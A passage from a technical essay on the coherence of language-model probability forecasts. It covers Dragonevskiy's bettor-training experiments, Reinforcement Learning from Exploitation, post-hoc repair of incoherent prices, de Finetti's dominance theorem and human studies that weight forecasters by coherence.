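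Training on facts alone also made the model less coherent than it was before any training. The profit on chains rose from 0.004 to 0.020, and the profit on statements joined by "and" rose from 0.070 to 0.118. With the bettor, these profits stayed close to their starting values, at 0.006 and 0.069. Dragonevskiy's theory of bounded bettors had predicted that training on pairs of statements would not make a model more coherent on groups of three. He reads the E-A1 results as showing that the bettor prevented damage, not that it improved the original model.

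### Adding a penalty for being wrong

In E-A1b, Dragonevskiy set $\mu$ to 0.5, which added a Brier penalty on statements in the bettor's books whose truth was known. If a statement was true, the target was 1 for the statement and 0 for its negation. Invented statements had no target, because 0.5 is an honest answer to them. When a statement is known to be true, the model can avoid both penalties only by pricing it at 1 and its negation at 0.

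This time the results met every criterion, over ten runs with the bettor and ten without. With the bettor, the profit on negations was 193 times lower, the profit between formats was 2.8 times lower, and accuracy on facts was slightly higher. The profit on chains even fell below its level for the untrained model, so this time the bettor improved the model as well as preventing damage.

The stability criterion required 8 of the 10 runs to avoid collapse, and exactly 8 did. One of the other two had really deteriorated, while the second scored 84.0% on chain questions, just below the 85% minimum.

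The Brier penalty may not be what prevented the collapse, because E-A1b differed in two other ways. Dragonevskiy lowered the weight on the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3. He also saved a version of the model every 200 steps and kept the best one, judged by its accuracy on facts and its profits on separate validation questions. Four further runs with the old weight of 1 also did well, with 95% accuracy on chain questions, so the lower weight is not the whole explanation. The saving rule might still explain the improvement, since it could replace a collapsed model with a version saved before the collapse. None of the experiments tried the Brier penalty without that rule.

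### A larger model and a bettor that has to learn

E-A2 repeated the training in four runs on a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to 0.000, but the training didn't meet the other criteria. Profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, a factor of 1.9, while the criterion required a factor of 2. One run collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the threshold for stability. Dragonevskiy used the saving rule here too, so that rule can't be enough to prevent a collapse.

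Later he tried two other settings, with two runs each. One halved the weight on the bettor's profit, and the other raised the weight on the Brier penalty from 0.5 to 0.8. All four runs trained successfully, with accuracies of 76% to 80% on facts and at least 98% on chain questions. This suggests that the balance between the two terms matters and that developers would have to find the right balance again for each model size, although four runs are too few to conclude much more.

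The second half of E-A2 used the small model again and replaced the bettor's formula with a small neural network that learned where to bet. The network divided its stake among eight possible books, four genuine and four decoys. Each decoy paired a statement with the negation of an unrelated one, so it could not guarantee a profit. The network's inputs were the prices and some surface features, such as whether a sentence contained a negation and how many words two sentences shared. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine books, up from about half.

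Training against this learned bettor reduced the model's profits about as much as training against the formula had, and met all the criteria. Accuracy on chain questions, which was not one of the criteria, averaged only 74%. Dragonevskiy presents this as evidence that a bettor can find contradictions without anyone pointing them out. That seems too strong, because the network only chose from a list of eight, and shared words were a good clue to which pairs belonged together. Finding contradictory claims in a model's ordinary writing would be much harder, and he has not tested it.

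### The bettor's share of the improvement

A Brier penalty pushes the probabilities of a statement and its negation toward 1 and 0, so it could improve coherence without any bettor. E-A3 tested this by removing the bettor and keeping the rest of E-A1b.

| | Facts only | Facts and Brier penalty | Facts, Brier penalty and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
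| Mean profit between formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The Brier penalty alone lowered the profit on negations by a factor of 2.4, and training against the bettor lowered it by a further factor of about 80. The penalty didn't lower the profit between formats, so the whole improvement there came from the bettor, whose term was the only part of the objective that compared the two formats directly.

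Dragonevskiy also repeated the training in six runs on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The median profit on negations fell from 0.086 to nearly zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, so the model had become almost perfectly coherent on most pairs but was still badly exploitable on a few. The median alone would not have shown this, as with the planned measure in E-A0. Profit between formats halved, and accuracy on facts was 82%, against 78% without the bettor.

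He tested whether the trained Phi model's coherence depended on the wording of the negations. During training, every negation had begun with the Russian for "it is not the case that". When he changed this to "it is false that", the median profit rose almost 700-fold, from 0.0000076 to 0.0052, but was still 24 times less than for the model without the bettor. Most of what the model learned carried over to the new phrase, though its near-perfect score came partly from practice with the old one.

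### Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation

Matta, Naphade and Zou propose a similar method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*. The method takes a model that has already gone through its main training and penalizes it for the Dutch books that a bettor can make against it, using four templates of related questions. This improved coherence more than fine-tuning with the Brier score did, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others.

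The comparison somewhat favors the method because it measures what only that method trained for directly. A model could also have done well on many coherence checks by learning to answer 0.5 more often, so it would help to see its accuracy too.

CoherenceBench, the benchmark that Matta and colleagues introduce with the method, tests whether confidence estimates are faithful and useful, as well as whether they obey the structural rules of probability. Common ways of estimating a model's confidence assigned lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Standard corrections for calibration left the structural violations unchanged. Training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning made the estimates more useful without making them coherent. The same team's *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* presents the benchmark and these findings without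 the training method.

Together with E-A1, these results suggest that developers can make a model's confidence more useful without making it coherent, or make its prices coherent without making them useful.

### Repairing the answers afterwards

Developers can also correct the model's answers without changing the model. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper do this in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025) by processing the outputs of models that are open to exploitation. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) uses the laws of probability to recover probabilities from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model.

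Repairing a set of prices makes the bettor's profit 0 by construction, so the profit can't show whether the repair helped. Dragonevskiy checked accuracy instead. As part of E-A3, he took an untrained model's prices for 206 pairs of statements about the real world and moved each pair's prices to the nearest coherent ones. For statements paired with their negations, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. For pairs that should have had the same price, it fell from 50.0% to 46.8%.

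A simple example shows how a repair can make answers less accurate. Suppose a model prices a true statement at 0.55 in one wording and 0.30 in another. One of these answers is on the right side of one half. The repair moves both to 0.425, and now both are on the wrong side. When two answers conflict like this, the more confident one prevails, so the repair improves accuracy only if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. In this experiment, that seems to have been true of the negations but not of the other pairs. (The Brier score in the example still improves, from 0.346 to 0.331, as a theorem about such repairs guarantees.)

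Paleka and colleagues' ArbitrageForecaster has the same weakness, since it treats two conflicting answers alike regardless of the reasoning behind them. Training has an advantage over a repair, which can only use the answers it is given, because it can also change the model's answers using other information, such as the known facts in E-A1b.

### Training on outcomes instead

If coherence training can damage accuracy, does training for accuracy improve coherence? Chandak and colleagues provide some evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on the outcomes of news events and only afterwards tested it on the ten consistency checks.

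They had language models write about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025. The model being trained had to name its best guess and state a probability $q$ that the guess was right. For a right guess it received $1 - (1-q)^2$, and for a wrong one it lost $q^2$. If the guess has a chance $m$ of being right, the expected reward is

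$$m\,(2q - q^2) - (1-m)\,q^2 = 2mq - q^2.$$

The expected reward is highest, at $m^2$, when $q$ equals $m$, so the model does best by reporting its actual confidence.

With this reward alone, the model began to answer "Unknown", with a confidence near 0, to about 40% of the questions, because guessing on hard questions added almost nothing to its reward. When the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving it with 10% confidence earns only 0.01 on average, and "Unknown" earns 0. Chandak and colleagues added 1 point for every correct guess, which raises the expected reward in this case from 0.01 to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. So training for accuracy can also produce empty answers, even with a scoring rule that rewards honesty.

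By the end of training, the model was a much better forecaster. On 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. Its coherence improved much less. The arbitrage metric fell by 15%, according to both the paper's detailed table and the team's post about the project, *OpenForecaster*. The frequentist metric fell by only 4%, according to the post.

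Some checks improved much more than others. The arbitrage score fell by 67% on the consequence check and by 33% on paraphrases, but by only 3% on the double conditional, and it rose on negation. Most of the training questions had a name or a place as the answer, and the reward did not compare a question with its opposite. In Dragonevskiy's experiment without the bettor, the Brier penalty also covered the negations, and the profit on them fell by more than half. In his runs on facts alone, which had no Brier penalty, coherence on negations got worse. Training on the truth seems to improve coherence mainly where it scores the model's probabilities on all the related statements.

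This limits what outcome training can do for forecasts about 2070. Developers can train a model on thousands of settled questions and hope that the improvement carries over to distant ones, as it partly did for the questions about events up to 2028. But for the 2070 forecasts, they can use only the consistency checks to test whether it did.

### One measure for training and testing

Testers usually keep some questions secret in case a model has trained for their test. This helps against memorized answers and practiced wordings, as the change to "it is false that" showed. It doesn't help against empty answers, because a model that has learned to answer 0.5 will also pass negation checks it wasn't trained on. Dragonevskiy recommends fixing the bettor used for an audit in advance and never using the one the model trained against. This is sensible, but a new bettor who trades on the same kinds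 of pair will find nothing wrong with 0.5 either.

A tester therefore has to report a measure on which empty answers score badly, such as accuracy on settled questions. Measuring how often a model commits to an answer is not enough, since TinyLlama committed far more often than the other models and contradicted itself on every problem. Accuracy can also be too lenient, depending on how it is scored. Dragonevskiy's measure counts prices of 0.51 and 0.99 for a true statement as equally correct. A model that had learned to express certainty about everything could pass his accuracy test and the bettor's checks, yet still give dangerous advice on questions where 0.6 is the right answer. A Brier score on questions whose answers the model could not have known would reveal this overconfidence.

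The same measure can also mean different things for different models. Paleka and his co-authors found that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but as far as anyone knows, the models they studied had not trained on those checks. In E-A1, the bettor's profit fell a hundredfold, while accuracy on facts was lower than without the bettor. If one company trains its model against the bettor and another doesn't, a lower profit against the first model mostly shows that the company trained for it. The profit still correctly measures how far the tested answers contradict each other, but it is much less useful as evidence of anything else, such as accuracy.

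## How far coherence predicts accuracy

Among models that were not trained against a bettor, the more coherent forecasters have tended to be more accurate. Part of this link is mathematical, because for any set of prices that contradict each other, there is a coherent set that would have scored better whatever happened. This guaranteed improvement is usually small, and the rest of the link depends on why forecasters contradict themselves.

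### Better in every outcome

One forecast dominates another if its total penalty is lower in every possible outcome. De Finetti published a two-part theorem about dominance for squared error in 1974, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended it to a much wider class of penalties.

- Some coherent set of prices dominates every incoherent set.
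- If a set of prices is coherent, any other set does worse in at least one outcome.

For squared error, the nearest coherent prices will always do. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance, which takes all the changes in price into account, whereas guaranteed profit depends only on the largest one. Let $p$ be the list of stated prices, $c$ the nearest coherent list, and $v_j$ the list of truth values in outcome $j$. Then

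$$\|p - v_j\|^2 - \|c - v_j\|^2 \;\ge\; \|p - c\|^2 \quad \text{for every outcome } j.$$

The left side is the drop in total squared error, so moving to the nearest coherent prices lowers the error by at least the squared distance moved. The proof takes three steps.

1. The coherent prices form a region without dents, and the outcomes are its corners. Every point on the straight line from $c$ to $v_j$ is therefore coherent too.
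2. Go a small fraction $t$ of the way along that line. The squared distance to $p$ becomes $\|p-c\|^2 - 2t\,(p-c)\cdot(v_j-c) + t^2\|v_j-c\|^2$. If $(p-c)\cdot(v_j-c)$ were positive, this would be smaller than $\|p-c\|^2$ for small enough $t$, and $c$ would not be the nearest coherent point. So the product is zero or negative.
3. Expanding the stated prices' error gives $\|p-v_j\|^2 = \|p-c\|^2 + \|c-v_j\|^2 - 2\,(p-c)\cdot(v_j-c)$. By step 2, the last term can only add to the total, which gives the inequality. ∎

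The second half of the theorem can be proved just by comparing expected errors. A coherent set of prices has the lowest expected squared error under the probability distribution it comes from. Any other set has a higher expected error under that distribution, so its error must be higher in at least one outcome.

Dragonevskiy points out that the same proof covers partial checks. The prices that pass all the checks of a bettor limited to a few statements also form a convex region that contains every outcome. Moving prices from outside that region to its nearest point therefore also lowers their squared error, even if contradictions remain that only a stronger bettor could find.

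For the Mars prices of 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest coherent prices are 0.5 and 0.5. The table gives total squared errors, which are twice the Brier score because there are two statements.

| Prices for "people live on Mars" and "nobody does" | Error if people live there | Error if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
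| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The repair moves each price by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.02, which equals the improvement in both columns. In the second row, the prices move only half as far, which gives three quarters of that improvement. De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017 that moving any part of the way toward the nearest coherent prices reduces both the incoherence and the error in every outcome.

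Other ways of becoming coherent are not guaranteed to reduce the error. Changing the probabilities that people do and don't live on Mars from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 removes the contradiction, but it more than triples the error if nobody lives there. The change lowers the expected error only if the chance that people live there is above about 69%.

The improvement can also be larger than the squared distance. Predd and colleagues consider an event E that can't happen without another event F, and a forecaster who gives E a probability of 0.95 and F only 0.55.

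| What happens | Incoherent 0.95 and 0.55 | Their coherent alternative, 0.6 and 0.9 | Nearest coherent prices, 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both E and F | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Only F | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent forecasts beat the incoherent one in every row. The improvement is 0.08 in the top and bottom rows, which equals the squared distance to the nearest coherent prices, but 0.48 in the middle row. Neither coherent forecast dominates the other, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

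### Which penalties the theorem covers

The theorem holds for any continuous scoring rule that is proper, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state their real probabilities. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that no condition weaker than that is enough.

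Absolute error is not proper. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.47 for reporting 65%. The guarantee also does not hold for absolute error. Repairing the Mars prices leaves their total absolute error at 1.

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives the guaranteed improvement for each proper scoring rule. For the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of $-\log p$ for a true statement and $-\log(1-p)$ for a false one, repairing the Mars prices lowers the penalty by 0.041. The arbitrage metric for the same prices was also 0.041, because the logarithmic market maker pays a bettor exactly the difference between the logarithmic scores of the old and new prices. So when none of the questions is conditional, the arbitrage metric is the largest improvement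 in the logarithmic score that any other prices could guarantee.

### The part of an error that a bettor can find

For a statement and its negation, the total squared error splits neatly in two. If the prices are $x$ and $y$ and the statement is true, the error is

$$\frac{(x+y-1)^2}{2} + \frac{(1-x+y)^2}{2}.$$

If the statement is false, $x$ and $y$ trade places. The first term is the squared distance from the coherent prices. It doesn't depend on the outcome, so a tester can calculate it before the outcome is known, and repairing the prices removes it. The second term depends on the outcome and stays the same after the repair. For prices of 0.6 and 0.6, the terms are 0.02 and 0.50. For prices of 0.9 and 0.1, they are 0 and 1.62 if the statement is false. The first term is at most 0.5, while the second can reach 2.

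A coherent forecast can be very inaccurate. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) describes someone who gives a 99% probability to the claim that HIV is not the cause of AIDS and 1% to the claim that it is, which is coherent because the two add up to 100%. Someone else gives 99.9% to HIV being the cause and 1% to it not being the cause, which adds up to 100.9%. A bettor could make a small sure profit from the second person, but that person's total squared error is only about 0.0001, compared with 1.96 for the first. A belief similar to the first person's in the South African government under Thabo Mbeki delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

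With more than two statements, the guaranteed profit still gives a rough lower limit on how much a repair would lower the Brier score. If the guaranteed profit is $G$, a repair has to move at least one price by $G$ or more, so the squared distance between the old and new prices is at least $G^2$. The Brier score averages over $n$ statements, so the repair must lower it by at least $G^2/n$.

In the stock-return tests by Andrews and Sarkar, someone betting against the worst model on 14 events could guarantee an average profit of 0.1994. The model's contradictions must therefore add at least $0.1994^2/14$, or about 0.0028, to its mean Brier score. The profit varied from day to day, but this only raises the minimum, because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The best and worst Brier scores among the fifteen models differed by 0.019, so the minimum is about 15%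 of that gap.

The contradictions could have reduced accuracy much more than that. If every one of the 14 prices had been 0.1994 away from its nearest coherent value, the loss of accuracy would have been 0.040, about twice the whole range, but the guaranteed profit would have been the same. A tester who wants to know how much incoherence reduces accuracy should also report the squared distance, which can be calculated from the same information.

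### Why coherent models tend to be accurate

The rank correlation between profit and Brier score in those tests was 0.91. Some of this correlation arises because contradictions in a model's probabilities raise its Brier score directly. But that effect is too small to explain much of the correlation among the better models. If a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.0021 against a model on every list, making the model's probabilities coherent would lower its Brier score by at most 0.000005.

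A more important cause is noise, meaning errors that vary from one question to the next, even if the model repeats them when asked again. A coherent forecaster's 14 prices depend on only three numbers, because four probabilities that add up to 1 leave three to choose. Independent errors can move the 14 prices in 14 different directions, 11 of which break coherence. So if a forecaster's only fault is a little noise, moving to the nearest coherent prices would on average remove about 11/14, or 79%, of the squared error from that noise. If the only prices were for a statement and its negation, this correction would remove half.

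General ability also contributes to the link between coherence and accuracy. A model that reads questions carefully and counts correctly will make fewer mistakes of every kind. It may also be coherent as a result, because correct answers to related questions agree with each other. This effect is strongest when the models differ widely in ability. In the news forecasts, scores on a general exam predicted the Brier score almost as well as the combined arbitrage metric did.

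How strongly coherence predicts accuracy also depends on the kind of task. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, distinguishes two routes from coherence to accuracy in human judgment. On the *causal* route, people need the laws of probability to work out the right answer from information they already have. On the *diagnostic* route, coherence is only a sign that someone knows the facts. The stock-return tests seem closer to the causal route, because the past returns were in the prompt and counting them correctly gave a reasonable forecast. News forecasts depend more on knowledge of the world, which may be one reason their correlations were weaker and varied so much from check to check.

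### Comparing models, repairing one, trusting an answer

These causes support using coherence to compare models of very different ability, if none was trained on the checks. The support is weaker for models of similar ability. In the stock-return tests, most pairs of models had Brier scores too close to show whether the more coherent model was more accurate.

A correlation between coherence and accuracy across models doesn't imply that making one model more coherent will make it more accurate. Strong models may be coherent because they know more, and removing a weak model's contradictions does not give it that knowledge. Training can also produce answers that are coherent but uninformative.

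The dominance theorem guarantees that a repair lowers only the total error over all the related questions. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to a true statement and 0.6 to its negation, and a repair changes these to 0.45 and 0.55. The squared error on the negation falls from 0.36 to 0.3025, but the squared error on the original statement rises from 0.25 to 0.3025. The total falls slightly, from 0.61 to 0.605, but someone who wanted only the forecast for the original statement is worse off.

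This helps explain why the Brier score got worse when Paleka and his co-authors used negations to correct forecasts, a result that might seem to contradict the theorem. They scored only the original questions, so the score included the accuracy lost on those questions but not the accuracy gained on the negations.

In deciding whether to trust a single answer, finding a contradiction is more informative than finding none. If a model gives 0.6 to both Mars statements, the two answers can't both be right, whatever happens. If it gives 0.9 and 0.1, the answers could reflect deep knowledge or a confident mistake. Which is more likely depends on how often confident, consistent answers are wrong, and researchers have studied this in people.

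### Weighting people by their coherence

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) used coherence to decide whose judgments should count most in a group. In two experiments, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was.

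The researchers moved each student's answers to the nearest coherent set, then gave more weight to students whose answers needed less correction. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

Some students said 50% when they meant that they had no idea. Comparing a claim with its negation can't reveal such answers, because 50% and 50% correctly add up to 100%. The method therefore worked better when the researchers ignored negations and relied on the rule that the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability for "one of the two".

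Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the data to separate the effect of the weights from that of the repair. They repaired everyone's answers first, then compared weighted and unweighted averages of the repaired answers for simulated groups of up to 100 students. The weights reduced the mean absolute error by up to 21.4%.

The weights worked better when about 60 other questions separated the related statements than when the students saw them together. People find it harder to be coherent when they can't remember their earlier answers, and this difficulty makes their coherence more informative. Students who know that Armstrong was first will give matching answers anyway, while those who are guessing will often contradict themselves. When the statements appear together, even students who are guessing can make their numbers add up.

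The same reasoning favors separate chats for testing language models. Coherence within a single reply probably says less about how good the forecasts are.

Coherence was much less useful for identifying people who were accurate in general. When Collins and colleagues based a student's weight for one topic on coherence about the *other* 59, the gains were small if the related statements were far apart and almost nonexistent if they were together. A student who knows about the moon landings may know nothing about another topic. This is discouraging for a tester who hopes to use coherence on one set of questions to find a good forecaster on another.

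The result was more promising for a task that required calculation. In an earlier study, 2,858 participants received statistics about two fictional species of turtle and used them to estimate other probabilities, which could be calculated exactly with Bayes' rule. Weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 38.0%, and coherence on one part of the task predicted accuracy on another reasonably well.

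Even here, the method could backfire. Four participants answered 50% to every question, which happened to be coherent, but their average error was about 0.25. With the most extreme weights, larger groups sometimes did worse because they were more likely to include one of these people. On the general-knowledge questions, some students were certain of the wrong answer and consistent about it, so they received the same weight as experts.

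Weighting also improves accuracy on larger and more realistic datasets. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang et al., 2011) combined nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Giving more weight to people who seemed credible made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than those from a repair that treated everyone equally. Collins and colleagues also cite research in which superforecasters did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. Superforecasters are an elite group, so this comparison may be of little help in ranking forecasters of similar skill.

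### What incoherence costs people

Some human evidence shows no link between coherence and accuracy. In a 2016 study by Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 125 academics, almost all of them economists, estimated how common prostate cancer is, how often a screening test for it is right, and what a positive result means. The researchers measured how consistent these estimates were under Bayes' rule and how close they were to the medical evidence. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

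With 125 people, a measured correlation of zero makes a true correlation above about 0.18 unlikely, so the study is evidence against a strong link in this group. The result fits the distinction between the two routes. Economists can learn Bayes' rule without learning anything about prostate cancer, so their coherence may come from training in probability rather than knowledge of the subject, much as a model's may come from training against a bettor.

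Arkes and colleagues also looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps, in which someone with circular preferences pays again and again to swap one option for another. None showed anyone being continually exploited this way. They also searched for articles on preference reversals, where people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Only four of the 1,036 they found tested whether the reversals cost money. In those four, people mostly learned from their losses. In one experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of exploitation.

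Arkes and his co-authors then asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. The replies named ten studies, of which only one seemed worth a closer look. Its participants had placed bets that broke a law of probability, but the bets were hypothetical. They stress that this lack of evidence doesn't show incoherence is harmless, since hardly anyone had looked for harm.

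Most of this research concerns people's choices, so it has little bearing on whether coherent probabilities are accurate. Its most reassuring finding is that people stopped making exploitable choices after losing money a few times. This doesn't apply to language models, because a model with fixed weights that starts each chat afresh cannot learn from its losses.

### Errors that all the answers share

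A bettor can exploit noise because it makes related answers inconsistent with each other, but a mistake that affects all the answers consistently offers no guaranteed profit. Suppose a forecaster in the stock-return tests believes that returns follow a bell curve with half their real standard deviation. It gives a return below −1 a probability of 0.023 instead of the correct 0.159, and a return between −1 and 0 a probability of 0.477 instead of 0.341. All 14 prices follow from the same belief, so the guaranteed profit is 0.

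If real returns follow the wider bell curve, this mistake adds 0.021 to the expected Brier score, which is more than the entire range across the fifteen models. The forecaster would therefore probably rank last for accuracy, even though it would rank first for coherence. The increase is also over seven times the minimum that contradictions add to the worst model's score.

More thorough coherence testing wouldn't expose the false belief, because the belief also implies coherent prices for every combination of days and every rewording. If the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule, its prices will also change coherently as news arrives.

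Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem if they learned the same mistake from similar training data. Averaging their forecasts reduces independent errors but not a shared bias, and weighting by coherence can make that bias worse. Suppose two models give the Mars statements 0.9 and 0.1 because both overestimate the prospects for space travel, while a third, incoherent model gives 0.5 and 0.6. If we lower the third model's prices to 0.45 and 0.55 so that they sum to 1, and then average all three models equally, the forecast for people living on Mars is 0.75. If we give all the weight to the coherent models, it is 0.9. If nobody lives there in 2070, the squared error will be 0.56 for the equal average and 0.81 for the coherent models' forecast.

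Only settled questions that such a bias affects can reveal it. For the optimistic models, those might be questions about when crewed missions would launch or how much they would cost. A good record on elections and football matches would not show whether the models have the bias.
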